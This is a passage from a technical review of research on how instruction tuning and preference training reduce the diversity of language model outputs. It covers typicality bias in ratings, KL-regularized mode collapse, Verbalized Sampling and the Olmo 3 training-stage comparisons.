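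Raters liked the base model's poems least of the three models', giving them a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15. West and Potts reply that people judge art by its best examples, not its average, and that preference may be a poor guide to artistic merit. Their argument has some merit, because a poet who can discard nineteen drafts out of twenty gains more from a model whose drafts vary widely, even if most are bad. But these results suggest that a user who asks for only one poem would usually prefer an aligned model's.

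### From randomness to creativity

West and Potts treat random numbers, games and poems as tests of one capacity, unpredictability. Random numbers and games have a known ideal, but poems about coffee do not. A request for a uniform random number, for example, specifies exactly how often each answer should appear. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, separate two corresponding faults. A model can fail to match a distribution that the prompt specifies, or it can cover too little of the range of good answers when the prompt is open-ended.

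The first fault can be remedied without any imagination. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes a prompt that has a model write out a random string and derive its choice from it. With this prompt, a tuned model defended itself at rock-paper-scissors against ten strong programs that could see every earlier move. The method works much like a coin toss, which could choose the topic of a poem, but the model would still have to write the poem.

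There is some evidence that models that are better at imitating random processes also give better open-ended answers. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 448 random processes, such as dice-like draws, shuffled lists and the output of computer programs. It drew 100 answers from each model on each task and checked whether they could plausibly have come from the true process. Scores correlated strongly with usefulness scores on NoveltyBench and CREATE, two benchmarks for open-ended answers. But the small model Qwen-3.5-2B, which few people would expect to write the best stories of the three, passed 17.7 per cent of the tasks, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 15.2 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 4.7 per cent.

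A direct test of originality gave the opposite result to the poetry contest. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, compared the base model OLMo-7B with its aligned version. The training data are public, so they could count how many short word sequences in each output were absent from the data. For single lines of poetry, 41 per cent of the base model's five-word sequences were new, against 71 per cent of the aligned model's. GPT-4o also rated the aligned model's lines higher for quality, at 0.62 against 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. The aligned model also scored higher on both measures for story endings and practical puzzles, though its lead in originality was smaller. Raising the base model's temperature made its text more original but eventually spoiled its quality.

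This comparison covered one pair of models, and the poetry task closely matched the format of the aligned model's training. The measure is also weak. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 26 professional writers judge phrases from stories by people and by models. The writers counted a phrase as creative only if it was novel, made sense and suited its context. For phrases in the top quarter for new word sequences, about 91 per cent of judgements were "not creative". In text by OLMo models, but not in human writing, more unusual phrases were less likely to suit their context.

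This finding undermines the claim that OLMo's aligned version was more creative because its word sequences were new. It also gives a reason to doubt that a base model is creative because its lines are odd. The crowdworkers in the poetry contest judged originality separately from quality, so a strange line could win without being good.

Combining the models may provide both variety and quality. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), a base model and an aligned model produced text together. Human judges found the combined system's outputs the most creative for 79.6 per cent of NoveltyBench's prompts and 61.8 per cent of a set of real user requests. If this holds up, the base model contributes something the aligned model lacks, but variety alone isn't enough.

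### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

West and Potts's aligned models had been trained for several goals at once, so we can't tell from their results which goal was responsible. Jang, Kim and Lee (July 2026) looked more closely at instruction training in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. Their practical concern was surveys that use language models in place of people, where researchers treat each answer as if it came from a different respondent.

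The main model tested was GPT-4o, at a temperature of 1. When asked 200 times for a random integer from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78 per cent of calls. For a number from 1 to 10, it returned 7 in 97 per cent. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model complied but returned 37 in 52 per cent of calls.

Jang and colleagues then told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and it answered A all 200 times. When they swapped the probabilities, it answered B all 200 times. So the instruction affected the output, but the model gave only the likelier answer instead of varying its answers in the stated proportions.

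To measure the error they used *total variation distance*:

$$TV(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

Here $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ are the actual and intended shares of answer $x$. The distance is 0 when the two distributions match perfectly and 1 when they have no answers in common. If the target is 70% A and 30% B, always answering A gives a distance of 0.3.

Jang and colleagues tried eight prompts that asked for one answer at a time. Some told the model about its bias, and others gave examples or a step-by-step method. The average distance over five tasks stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. It fell to 0.03 when they asked for a list of 20 answers or for the probabilities themselves, so the model could describe the distribution even though it could not sample from it.

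The lists weren't really samples either, because their items came in nearly the same order each time. GPT-4o was producing a pattern with the right proportions, similar to the sequences without repetitions that West and Potts found. This behavior is useful because asking for many answers at once can produce variety that repeated requests don't. Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method that asks for several answers with their probabilities, relies on this.

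For the survey test, Jang and colleagues described imaginary respondents by race, sex, age, education, income and party. They combined five such descriptions with 20 opinion questions and put each of the 100 combinations to GPT-4o 50 times. All 50 answers were identical in 57 per cent of the combinations, and the same answer came up more than nine times out of ten in 80 per cent. Each description fits a large group of people who disagree among themselves, though any one of them might answer just as consistently. On a larger set of 100 questions, GPT-4o's direct estimates of the spread of public opinion differed from real survey results by an average distance of 0.22, compared with 0.46 for the pooled answers of 100 imaginary respondents.

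Several experiments connect the failure to instruction training. In three model families, the tuned version was further from the target distributions than its base model. The distance was 0.34 for the tuned version against 0.19 for the base model in Llama 3.1, 0.45 against 0.20 in Mistral and 0.54 against 0.20 in Qwen2.5. Public descriptions of the Mistral model mention supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF, so RLHF isn't necessary for the effect. In OLMo 2, whose developers released the model from every training stage, the distance rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR.

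Long additional training didn't have the same effect in Qwen2.5-Coder, which is the Qwen2.5 base model with further pretraining on trillions of pieces of text that weren't instructions. Its distance was 0.17, slightly better than the original base model's.

The last experiment changed the amount of tuning directly. Jang and colleagues took the difference between the parameters of the tuned and base models and added a fraction of it, $\alpha$, to the base model:

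$$\theta = \theta_{\mathrm{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\mathrm{tuned}} - \theta_{\mathrm{base}})$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model, and 1.25 exaggerates the tuning. Across these three settings, the distance for Qwen2.5 rose from 0.20 to 0.46 and then 0.52. For the change from OLMo 2's base model to its SFT version, the distances were 0.24, 0.32 and 0.41. The prompt stayed the same throughout, so the increases must have come from the parameters.

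This is strong evidence against instruction training as developers carried it out on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but weaker evidence against obedience as a goal. Instruction data also teach a helpful manner and polite refusals, and each OLMo 2 stage built on the one before, so the experiments can't separate their effects. A cleaner test is reinforcement learning on instruction-following alone, which Olmo 3's developers have carried out. Besides, a model that is told to answer B three times in ten but always answers A is disobeying. Jang and colleagues point out that scoring one answer at a time rewards such repetition, as it did with the wedding-party stories. A model can then learn to satisfy each request separately while failing to follow any instruction about its answers as a whole.

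The size of the effect also varies a great deal among later models. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 47 in all 200 calls and Gemini 3 Flash returned 42 in 91 per cent. GPT-5.4's most common answer, 73, came up in only 11 per cent of its calls.

### The effect of the chat template

Aligned models usually receive a request inside a *chat template*, a fixed format with markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply should begin. West and Potts used these templates for the aligned models and gave the base model a bare instruction, sometimes worded slightly differently. This was sensible because each model got a format that suited it, but it means that the prompts differed as well as the alignment.

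Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, measured the effect of the template alone. They gave five tuned models the same requests, each with and without its own template, across nine tasks that included questions, story completion and recommendations. Answers were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons, including every story task for every model. For one set of short everyday stories, the average distance in meaning between Llama-3-8B-Instruct's completions was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it.

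Imitation templates with meaningless markers also reduced variety, as did the plain words "user" and "assistant". With the real template, the model's next-word entropy was lower early in the answer, so its answers settled on a direction sooner. Raising the temperature increased variety less with the template than without it. On a collection of fiction prompts, asking one small model to be creative only raised its diversity from 0.33 to 0.34, while removing the template raised it to 0.48.

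Some of this variety is probably worthless, because a tuned model may stray from its task without the template's markers. Yun and colleagues found signs of this in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model they trained on Tülu 3's instruction data. Removing the template from its prompts cut its score on IFEval, a test of obedience to explicit instructions, from 0.31 to 0.16. A reward model also gave its answers to general questions lower scores.

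They then trained the same base model on the same instructions without a template. This version matched the model with the template on IFEval (0.31) and did better on the general questions. Its diversity on the fiction prompts was 0.53, against 0.42 with the template, though the gain was only 0.01 to 0.03 on two sets of short everyday stories. At least in this small model, fiction could be more varied without the model being less obedient. Part of the narrowing seems to depend on a format that the model has learned to associate with a certain kind of answer.

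The template can't explain the whole loss, because Jang and colleagues found a loss even with the prompt held fixed. Tuning raised Qwen2.5's distance by about 0.34 when the tuned model used its template, and by about 0.26 when both models received the same plain prompt, which suggests that the template accounts for roughly a quarter of the increase. The format made almost no difference for OLMo 2's SFT version.

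### Random answers and different points of view

If everyone in a group answers at random, their answers vary, but the people don't differ from one another in any lasting way. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tried to measure lasting differences between individuals, which they call conceptual diversity. This is arguably closer to what readers want from different authors.

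In one task, researchers asked models which colour they associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". They simulated 150 people per model and took two answers from each. If people have their own associations, one person's two answers should be closer to each other than to other people's answers. The diversity score is based on how much closer they are, which should be about zero if everyone shares the same associations. Human participants in an earlier study scored 15.82.

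The second task was to answer questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A statistical model used the answers to estimate the probability that a population held more than one concept of the same thing. Among people, the probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians.

Murthy and colleagues compared five pairs of models with 7 billion parameters. In most pairs, both models had been trained to follow instructions, but only one had also had preference training, which uses feedback from people or another AI. The comparison therefore shows what preference training adds. On average, it lowered the colour score by about 0.5 and the probability of multiple concepts by about 0.08. Both effects were statistically significant, but the Gemma pair was an exception in some conditions. The colour task had only three complete pairs because two models gave too many invalid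 colours to include.

Giving the models imaginary identities helped less than putting scrambled, irrelevant text before the question. This result may reflect how the colour score works more than it reflects diversity, since the score counts differences in either direction and random noise alone can raise it. Even so, no model came close to the human score on colours, with or without preference training.

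## Helpfulness ratings that favour familiar text

West and Potts suspected that raters' taste for pleasant writing had shaped the aligned models' poems. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) developed this suspicion into a theory in *Verbalized Sampling*. They argue that raters tend to prefer familiar text even when a less familiar answer is just as good. They call this tendency *typicality bias*, and argue that training on such ratings concentrates a model's output on its most familiar answers. If they are right, the model would still give repetitive answers even if the reward model and the reinforcement learning were perfect.

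When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for a joke about coffee, all three told the same one. If most people are biased towards familiar text, that would explain why models from three companies gave the same answer. But the models probably also learned from much of the same web text, so the joke alone is weak evidence of such a bias.

### Evidence of the bias

Psychology gives some reason to expect a typicality bias. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, they judge text that is easy to read to be truer and better, and they examine a text less critically when it matches their expectations. None of this research was about rating a chatbot's answers, so Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which every model answer has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness.

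The researchers selected 6,874 pairs of answers in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. To measure familiarity independently of the raters, they computed each answer's average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. Base models learn in pretraining to give conventional text a high probability. The researchers then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to test whether the more probable answer in a pair also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

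More typical answers did tend to get higher ratings. The weight on typicality, $\alpha$, would be zero if raters didn't care about it, but the estimates were 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. The effect is clear but modest. If one answer is more typical than the other by one standard deviation of the typicality gaps across pairs, its chance of getting the higher rating is about 59 per cent instead of 50. When Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

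Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer is both more helpful and easier to predict than a muddled one, so part of the measured bias may be good judgement. Length could matter too, because raters often favour longer answers and the later words of a long answer are usually easier to predict. The fit had no separate term for clarity or length. It also covered helpfulness in general, and raters who prefer a conventional explanation of mortgages may not prefer conventional fiction. The best evidence on creative writing is still the small poetry contest, in which raters' preferences had no visible relation to originality.

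Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in four other preference datasets, using five base models to measure the probability of the answers in 2,500 pairs from each. The preferred answer was the more probable one in roughly 54 to 62 per cent of pairs, though this test didn't control for correctness. One of the datasets, UltraFeedback, contains judgements by GPT-4 instead of people, so the pattern also appears when a model does the rating.

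### How training amplifies a small bias

A 59 per cent chance of winning a comparison sounds harmless, but RLHF can turn it into something much larger. Zhang and colleagues start by splitting the reward into parts:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is how good the answer really is, the middle term is the bonus for typicality, and $\epsilon(x)$ is noise that is the same for every answer to a prompt. The ideal model under RLHF multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. With the three parts in place of $r$, this becomes

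$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta}\; e^{\,(\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\; e^{\,\epsilon(x)/\beta}$$

The last factor is the same for every answer, so it cancels when $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities. The factor before it is simply $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha/\beta}$, because an exponential undoes a logarithm. The old probability therefore appears twice, and the two powers add:

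$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\; e^{\,r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Without bias, $\gamma$ is 1. Any positive bias makes it larger, and raising probabilities to a power above 1 widens the gaps between them.

Suppose a base model produces three equally good jokes about coffee, 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time respectively. If $\gamma$ is 3, we cube each share to get 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, then rescale them to add up to one, which gives about 78, 17 and 5 per cent. The first joke was 2.5 times as common as the third and is now nearly 16 times as common, even though the two are equally good. The effective number of jokes has fallen from 2.8 to 1.9.

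The γ of 3 is only an illustration, and the measured bias doesn't give a real value for $\gamma$. Using 0.57 with a $\beta$ of 0.1 would make $\gamma$ 6.7 and give the first joke 97 per cent. But the 0.57 applies to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If each joke were 20 tokens long, the whole-answer weight would be 0.57/20, or about 0.03. With the same $\beta$, $\gamma$ would then be about 1.3 and the shares 55, 28 and 17 per cent, so all three jokes would still appear often. With a $\beta$ of 0.001, the value that Bai and colleagues used, $\gamma$ would be almost 30 and nearly every answer would be the first joke. The theory gives the direction of the effect, but its size depends heavily on $\beta$ and the length of the answers.

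The algebra also simplifies by using the same model to define typicality and as the reference for the KL penalty. In practice, the reference is usually the SFT model, which may already have a narrower range of outputs than the base model.

The bias matters most when answers are equally good. If one answer to a mathematics problem is right and the others are wrong, the difference in $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ will usually outweigh the bonus for typicality. But a story may have thousands of possible openings that are about equally good, and the bonus then determines which one is rated highest. So the theory predicts that variety will fall most in tasks like story writing, where people most want variety.

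### Collapse without biased raters

Other researchers had traced the problem to the algorithm. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) examined the model that RLHF would produce if training reached its optimum. In that model, a tiny difference in score can make one answer far more likely than another. If two answers start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher, a $\beta$ of 0.001 makes it about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other, though a gap of 0.1 may be only noise in the reward model. Equal scores leave the original ratio unchanged, so a rare answer stays rarer than a common one that is just as good. GX-Chen and colleagues also showed that reversing the direction of the KL divergence, which some developers had hoped would keep more variety, can still let a single answer dominate at the optimum.

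Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, used a different standard. They wanted a model to give answers in the same proportions in which people prefer them. Simply maximising the reward fails this test, because a model will always give an answer that 51 per cent of raters prefer and never the one that 49 per cent prefer. Adding the KL penalty doesn't solve the problem. With $\beta$ at 1, the final share of each answer is proportional to its share in the reference model multiplied by its share among raters:

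$$p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(y) \propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\; p_{\mathrm{raters}}(y)$$

Suppose the reference model tells a stock joke 80 per cent of the time and a rarer one 20 per cent, while 60 per cent of raters prefer the rarer joke. Multiplying each joke's starting probability by the share of raters who prefer it gives 0.32 for the stock joke and 0.12 for the rarer one, so the trained model will tell the rarer joke only 27 per cent of the time. If the rarer joke started at 1 per cent, it would end at about 1.5 per cent. Xiao and colleagues use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case, in which the reference model's starting probabilities almost eliminate a preference, and this can happen even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly.

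The researchers sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B to measure how unevenly real reference models divide probability between two answers. The reference model usually gave almost all the probability to one answer in the pair, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Length is one likely reason, since each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by another number below one. This limits what we can conclude about creative work, because a particular long story may be vastly less likely than a particular short one even if the model often writes long stories.

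As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a term that rewards entropy. Their first version made OPT-1.3B write nonsense, because most possible strings of words are meaningless. They then applied the entropy term only to answers that were plausible under the reference model. Compared with standard RLHF, this version reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by about 29 per cent for Llama-2-7B and 41 per cent for OPT-1.3B.

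The three theories differ most clearly when the raters have no bias. The table applies them to the coffee jokes, again assuming that training reaches its optimum.

| Case | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, before RLHF | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Biased raters, $\gamma$ = 3 | 78% | 17% | 5% |
| Unbiased raters, equal scores | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Unbiased raters, B scores 0.01 higher, $\beta$ = 0.001 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
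| Xiao and colleagues' ideal, equal preferences | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that removing the bias also removes the sharpening, so equally good jokes keep their old shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this holds only when the jokes' scores are exactly equal, which rarely happens with a reward model. Even a negligible gap can leave the model telling only one of the jokes. Xiao and colleagues would object even to keeping the old shares, because raters who like the jokes equally would want each one a third of the time.

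The theories also differ on which joke survives. Typicality bias favours the joke that was already most common, while an accidental difference in scores could favour any of them. Accidental differences in three companies' reward models would be unlikely to favour the same coffee joke, so typicality bias better explains why the models share it. But both causes can act together, because $\gamma$ depends on $\alpha/\beta$. Less biased ratings and a stronger KL penalty should each reduce the sharpening, at least in theory.

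GX-Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment without raters. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B to answer with either 1 or 2, and a program gave both answers the same reward. Across a range of values for $\beta$, the model ended up giving a single answer in all but one of the runs with ordinary training. In most runs this was 1, which the model had favoured from the start. Mode collapse can therefore happen without typicality bias in the ratings.

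The outcome was more extreme than the RLHF solution predicts, since equal rewards should have preserved the original mixture. One likely explanation is that a model receives the full reward whether or not it mixes its answers, so if one answer becomes more common by chance, the reward does not correct it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty can only oppose.

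GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, *Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation* (MARA), raises the reward for good answers that the reference model rarely gives. Every answer above a chosen quality threshold receives

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$$

where $z$ is the most common of the good answers. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, this is a typicality bonus with the sign reversed. It sets $\alpha$ to $-\beta$, so $\gamma$ becomes 0 and all the good answers become equally likely. With MARA, many of the runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

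The gains were smaller on open-ended requests. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real users' prompts with a reward model and counted the distinct answers it gave to a set of creative questions. The average was 4.0 before training, 3.9 and 4.0 after two standard methods, and 4.1 and 4.6 with two versions of MARA. MARA's answers also scored higher on a second reward model that was not used in training. But when compared using embeddings, they were no more varied in meaning than the answers after standard training.

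### Asking for several answers with probabilities

MARA requires retraining a model, whereas Zhang and colleagues' remedy is a prompt that anyone can use. In *Verbalized Sampling*, the user asks the model for several answers, usually five, with a numerical probability for each, and tells it to sample at random from the full range of possible answers. In another version, the user asks only for answers with a probability below 0.10, and lowering this threshold makes the answers more varied.

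The idea is that even a collapsed model gives different typical answers to different prompts. Its most typical reply to a request for a joke is a single stock joke, but its most typical reply to a request for five jokes is a list, which has to include others. If the user also asks for probabilities, the reply can indicate how common each joke was in the pretraining data. Zhang and colleagues proved that such a reply could reproduce the base model's distribution if the stated probabilities were accurate, which has to be tested by experiment.

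In one such experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 named US states and gave each a probability. Averaged over ten trials, these probabilities closely matched how often the states appear in RedPajama, a large public collection of pretraining text. But when asked directly for a state, the model kept naming California and Texas. Jang and colleagues later found that GPT-4o could similarly describe distributions that it could not sample from.

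Zhang and colleagues tested creative writing with 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, and collected 30 answers per prompt from each model. They measured diversity using embeddings and found that Verbalized Sampling made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the answers' quality. The table gives the diversity and quality results for poems with the standard version of the prompt, both on a scale from 0 to 100.

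| Model | Diversity, direct | Diversity, Verbalized Sampling | Quality, direct | Quality, Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.6 | 15.2 | 68.6 | 63.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.2 | 22.4 | 61.4 | 61.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4 | 28.2 | 65.6 | 65.0 |
| o3 | 13.2 | 26.0 | 77.0 | 77.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.4 | 28.0 | 48.7 | 41.5 |

Diversity rose for every model, but the effect on quality varied. GPT-4.1 and Llama lost several points of quality, while the other three lost almost nothing. Asking the models to reason before listing their answers raised the quality score of Gemini 2.5 Pro's poems to 73.4 but lowered GPT-4.1's to 60.5. Large models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as small models from the same companies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that small models handle the more complicated request less well.

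People noticed the difference too. For each kind of writing, 30 annotators compared pairs of texts that the same model had written on the same topic, and scored each pair from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The table gives the average scores for direct requests, a plain list without probabilities, and Verbalized Sampling.

| Task | Direct | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
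| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

With jokes, the plain list produced nearly all the improvement. With stories, it made almost no difference, but asking for probabilities helped. The annotators judged only how different the texts were, not which they would rather read. They agreed with each other less about poems than about stories or jokes.

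Asked for a joke about cars, one model gave the same joke five times, about a flat tyre and a fork in the road. With Verbalized Sampling, it gave five different jokes, including one about a Jedi who drives a Toy-Yoda and one about a sheep who drives a Lamb-orghini. These are familiar puns, so the gain in originality is doubtful. The stories changed more. When the opening was "Without a goodbye", three stories written without the method began with a woman named Elara vanishing and leaving her side of the bed cold. The stories written with it were about an email from an old friend, the death of the last star and a DJ who collapses in the middle of a song. Preference data may also contribute to recurring names such as Elara.

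Verbalized Sampling also made characters less agreeable. Zhang and colleagues had models play people being asked to donate to a children's charity. In one dialogue produced by direct prompting, the character gives a dollar and then exchanges thanks with the fundraiser for several turns. In one produced with Verbalized Sampling, the character complains about low wages, offers ten cents and then decides to keep the money for groceries. Across the test dialogues, Verbalized Sampling brought the distribution of donations closer to that of real people in the same situation. This suggests that an assistant's usual politeness can make its characters too compliant, but that the model can still write less compliant ones.

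Two tests suggest that this variety mostly did not come from mistakes. On 40 questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US state, Verbalized Sampling produced more of the correct answers, and nearly all its answers were still correct. In the second test, Zhang and colleagues had models write 1,000 competition mathematics questions and trained smaller models on them. Training on questions from direct requests lowered the smaller models' average accuracy from 32.8 to 30.6 per cent, while questions from the standard version of Verbalized Sampling raised it to 36.1 per cent and questions from a version that ran over several turns raised it to 37.5 per cent.

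Zhang and colleagues also report that Verbalized Sampling did not reduce safety or factual accuracy, so a model can give more varied answers and still refuse harmful requests. This is some evidence that harmlessness does not require sameness, although testing a prompt can't show how harmlessness training changed the model's ordinary answers.

### How much of the base model's variety survives?

To test how much variety each stage of training removes, Zhang and colleagues gave poem prompts to the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 models. The base model's diversity was 45.4 per cent. With direct requests, diversity fell to 20.8 per cent after SFT and 10.8 per cent after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed at around 30 per cent throughout post-training. The trained model could evidently still write many poems that it no longer produced when asked for just one. This supports the view that post-training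 selects among abilities the model already has.

The 66.8 per cent does not measure how much creative ability survived. Base models stray from the subject, which raises their diversity score, so some of the missing third may not be lost creativity. The measure can also overrate a method that produces lists. If a model returns the same five completely unrelated poems in each of six lists, only 75 of the 435 possible pairs among the 30 poems are identical, so the diversity score is 83 per cent even though the model wrote only five different poems. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's lists of random answers repeated themselves in much this way. A better test would count how many new ideas appear as the number of lists grows.

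The prompt's success also doesn't confirm that typicality bias caused the collapse, because asking for several answers could restore variety whether the cause was biased ratings, a small $\beta$ or a narrow set of training examples. To isolate the bias, researchers would have to train two models on the same prompts and answers, and remove the effect of typicality from one set of ratings. Zhang and colleagues propose correcting reward models for the bias, but leave this to future work.

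Their own figures suggest that the ratings are not the main cause in Tülu. About 70 per cent of the drop between the base model and the DPO model happened during SFT, before the model had learned from any preference comparisons. Typicality bias could still have contributed if people or models had favoured familiar text when they wrote or selected the SFT examples, much as raters' scores decided which samples text-davinci-002 imitated. But the bias would then have reached the model through those examples, and the formula for $\gamma$ would not describe its effect.

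## Olmo 3: which training stage and which data remove the variety

In Tülu 3, most of the variety in poems disappeared during SFT, but other researchers have blamed other stages. According to Karouzos and colleagues, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* attributed the loss in creative tasks to reward-based training, while later studies blamed DPO for narrow stories and SFT for narrow reasoning. These studies used models trained on different data, so the data rather than the stages may explain the disagreement. Testing this requires models that went through the same stages with different data.

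### Three paths from one base model

The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, released the Olmo 3 family of models in late 2025. It published everything that went into them, including a saved copy of the model from each training stage and the data used in that stage (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). Three training paths start from the same base model.

The Think path produces a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its developers used SFT on about 2.3 million examples, DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs and RLVR on about 105,000 prompts. The Instruct path produces a model that answers directly. It uses the same three stages but different data, with about 2.2 million SFT examples and 260,000 preference pairs. It also starts from the Think model after SFT rather than from the base model, which complicates the comparison. The RL-Zero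 path skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Each RL-Zero model was trained with one kind of reward, either for mathematics, code, following precise instructions or a general mixture.

In April 2026, Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 of these models, all with 7 billion parameters. They used 15 tasks: three in summarising, three in programming, four in reasoning, two in following instructions, one in story writing, and two sets of user questions meant to show whether a model imposes a single point of view. For most tasks, they used 500 prompts and collected 16 answers per prompt from each model. They deleted the Think models' reasoning before measuring, so the results cover only the final answers.

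They measured diversity in four ways. The first counts distinct short word sequences and corrects for length. The second is the average distance between sentence embeddings. The third, the Vendi score, converts the same embeddings into an effective number of different answers. In the fourth, another model judges whether sentences from two answers imply or contradict each other. The percentages below use embedding distance unless another measure is named.

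### What each stage removed

The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Path | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Two Olmo 3 training paths with the same stages lost variety at different points but ended with almost the same amount. Averaged over all tasks, sixteen answers from the base model were equivalent to about 3.4 different answers, and sixteen from either finished assistant were equivalent to about 1.8.

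Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep early loss in the Think path to its SFT examples, which came from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. SFT rewards a model for matching its examples, so the ideal result is a copy of whoever wrote them. If teacher A wrote a share $w$ of the answers and teacher B wrote the rest, that copy is

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = w\,p_A(y \mid x) + (1-w)\,p_B(y \mid x)$$

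Suppose the base model opens a story in twenty equally common ways and each of the two teachers uses only three. The trained model will use at most six, or three if the teachers share the same habits, however many examples they provide. Both teachers had also been through heavy post-training, so SFT may have passed on a lack of variety that reinforcement learning had created in them, as it may have done with text-davinci-002.

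The Instruct path provides some support for this explanation. Its SFT answers came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and training on them brought back some of the variety that the Think SFT stage had removed. The median recovery across tasks was 40 per cent of the loss, but it was only about 12 per cent in stories and at least 85 per cent in algebra, in predicting a program's output and in questions about common misconceptions. The three named sources are all OpenAI models, so the data may not have been much broader for fiction.

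The comparison also can't isolate the number of teachers. The two datasets differ in whether they include written reasoning, in their mix of tasks and in their use of external tools, and one model was trained on top of the other. A controlled test would keep the prompts and the number of examples fixed and change only who wrote the answers, but Karouzos and colleagues leave such tests to future work. They conclude that the data determine the loss of variety, but this comparison can show only that the two vary together, which is all they claim in some places. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* also attributes the problem to narrow fine-tuning data, and reports that it gets worse as models grow. If so, results from models with 7 billion parameters may understate the loss in larger ones.

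Karouzos and colleagues give a similar explanation for the difference at the DPO stage. The Think model was already so uniform that DPO had little variety left to remove, while the Instruct model still had some to lose. This can't fully explain the difference, because DPO also removed a larger share of the remaining variety from the Instruct model, more than a third compared with about a tenth for the Think model. The Instruct preference pairs were also different. Some relied on a GPT model's judgements, and Ettinger and colleagues adjusted the pairs to encourage short answers. That may have made the summaries more alike, and summaries of news articles were among the tasks where DPO removed the most variety. For stories, DPO removed similar shares of the remaining variety in the two paths, about 15 and 18 per cent.

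Reinforcement learning had the least consistent effect. It slightly increased the variety of the Think model's answers, mainly in code and summaries, and reduced the variety of the Instruct model's. The largest single loss was on school-level mathematics problems, where it reduced the Instruct model's diversity by an amount equal to 37 per cent of the base model's. Rewarding the right answer does not encourage a model to keep several ways of reaching it.

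### Rewarding obedience alone

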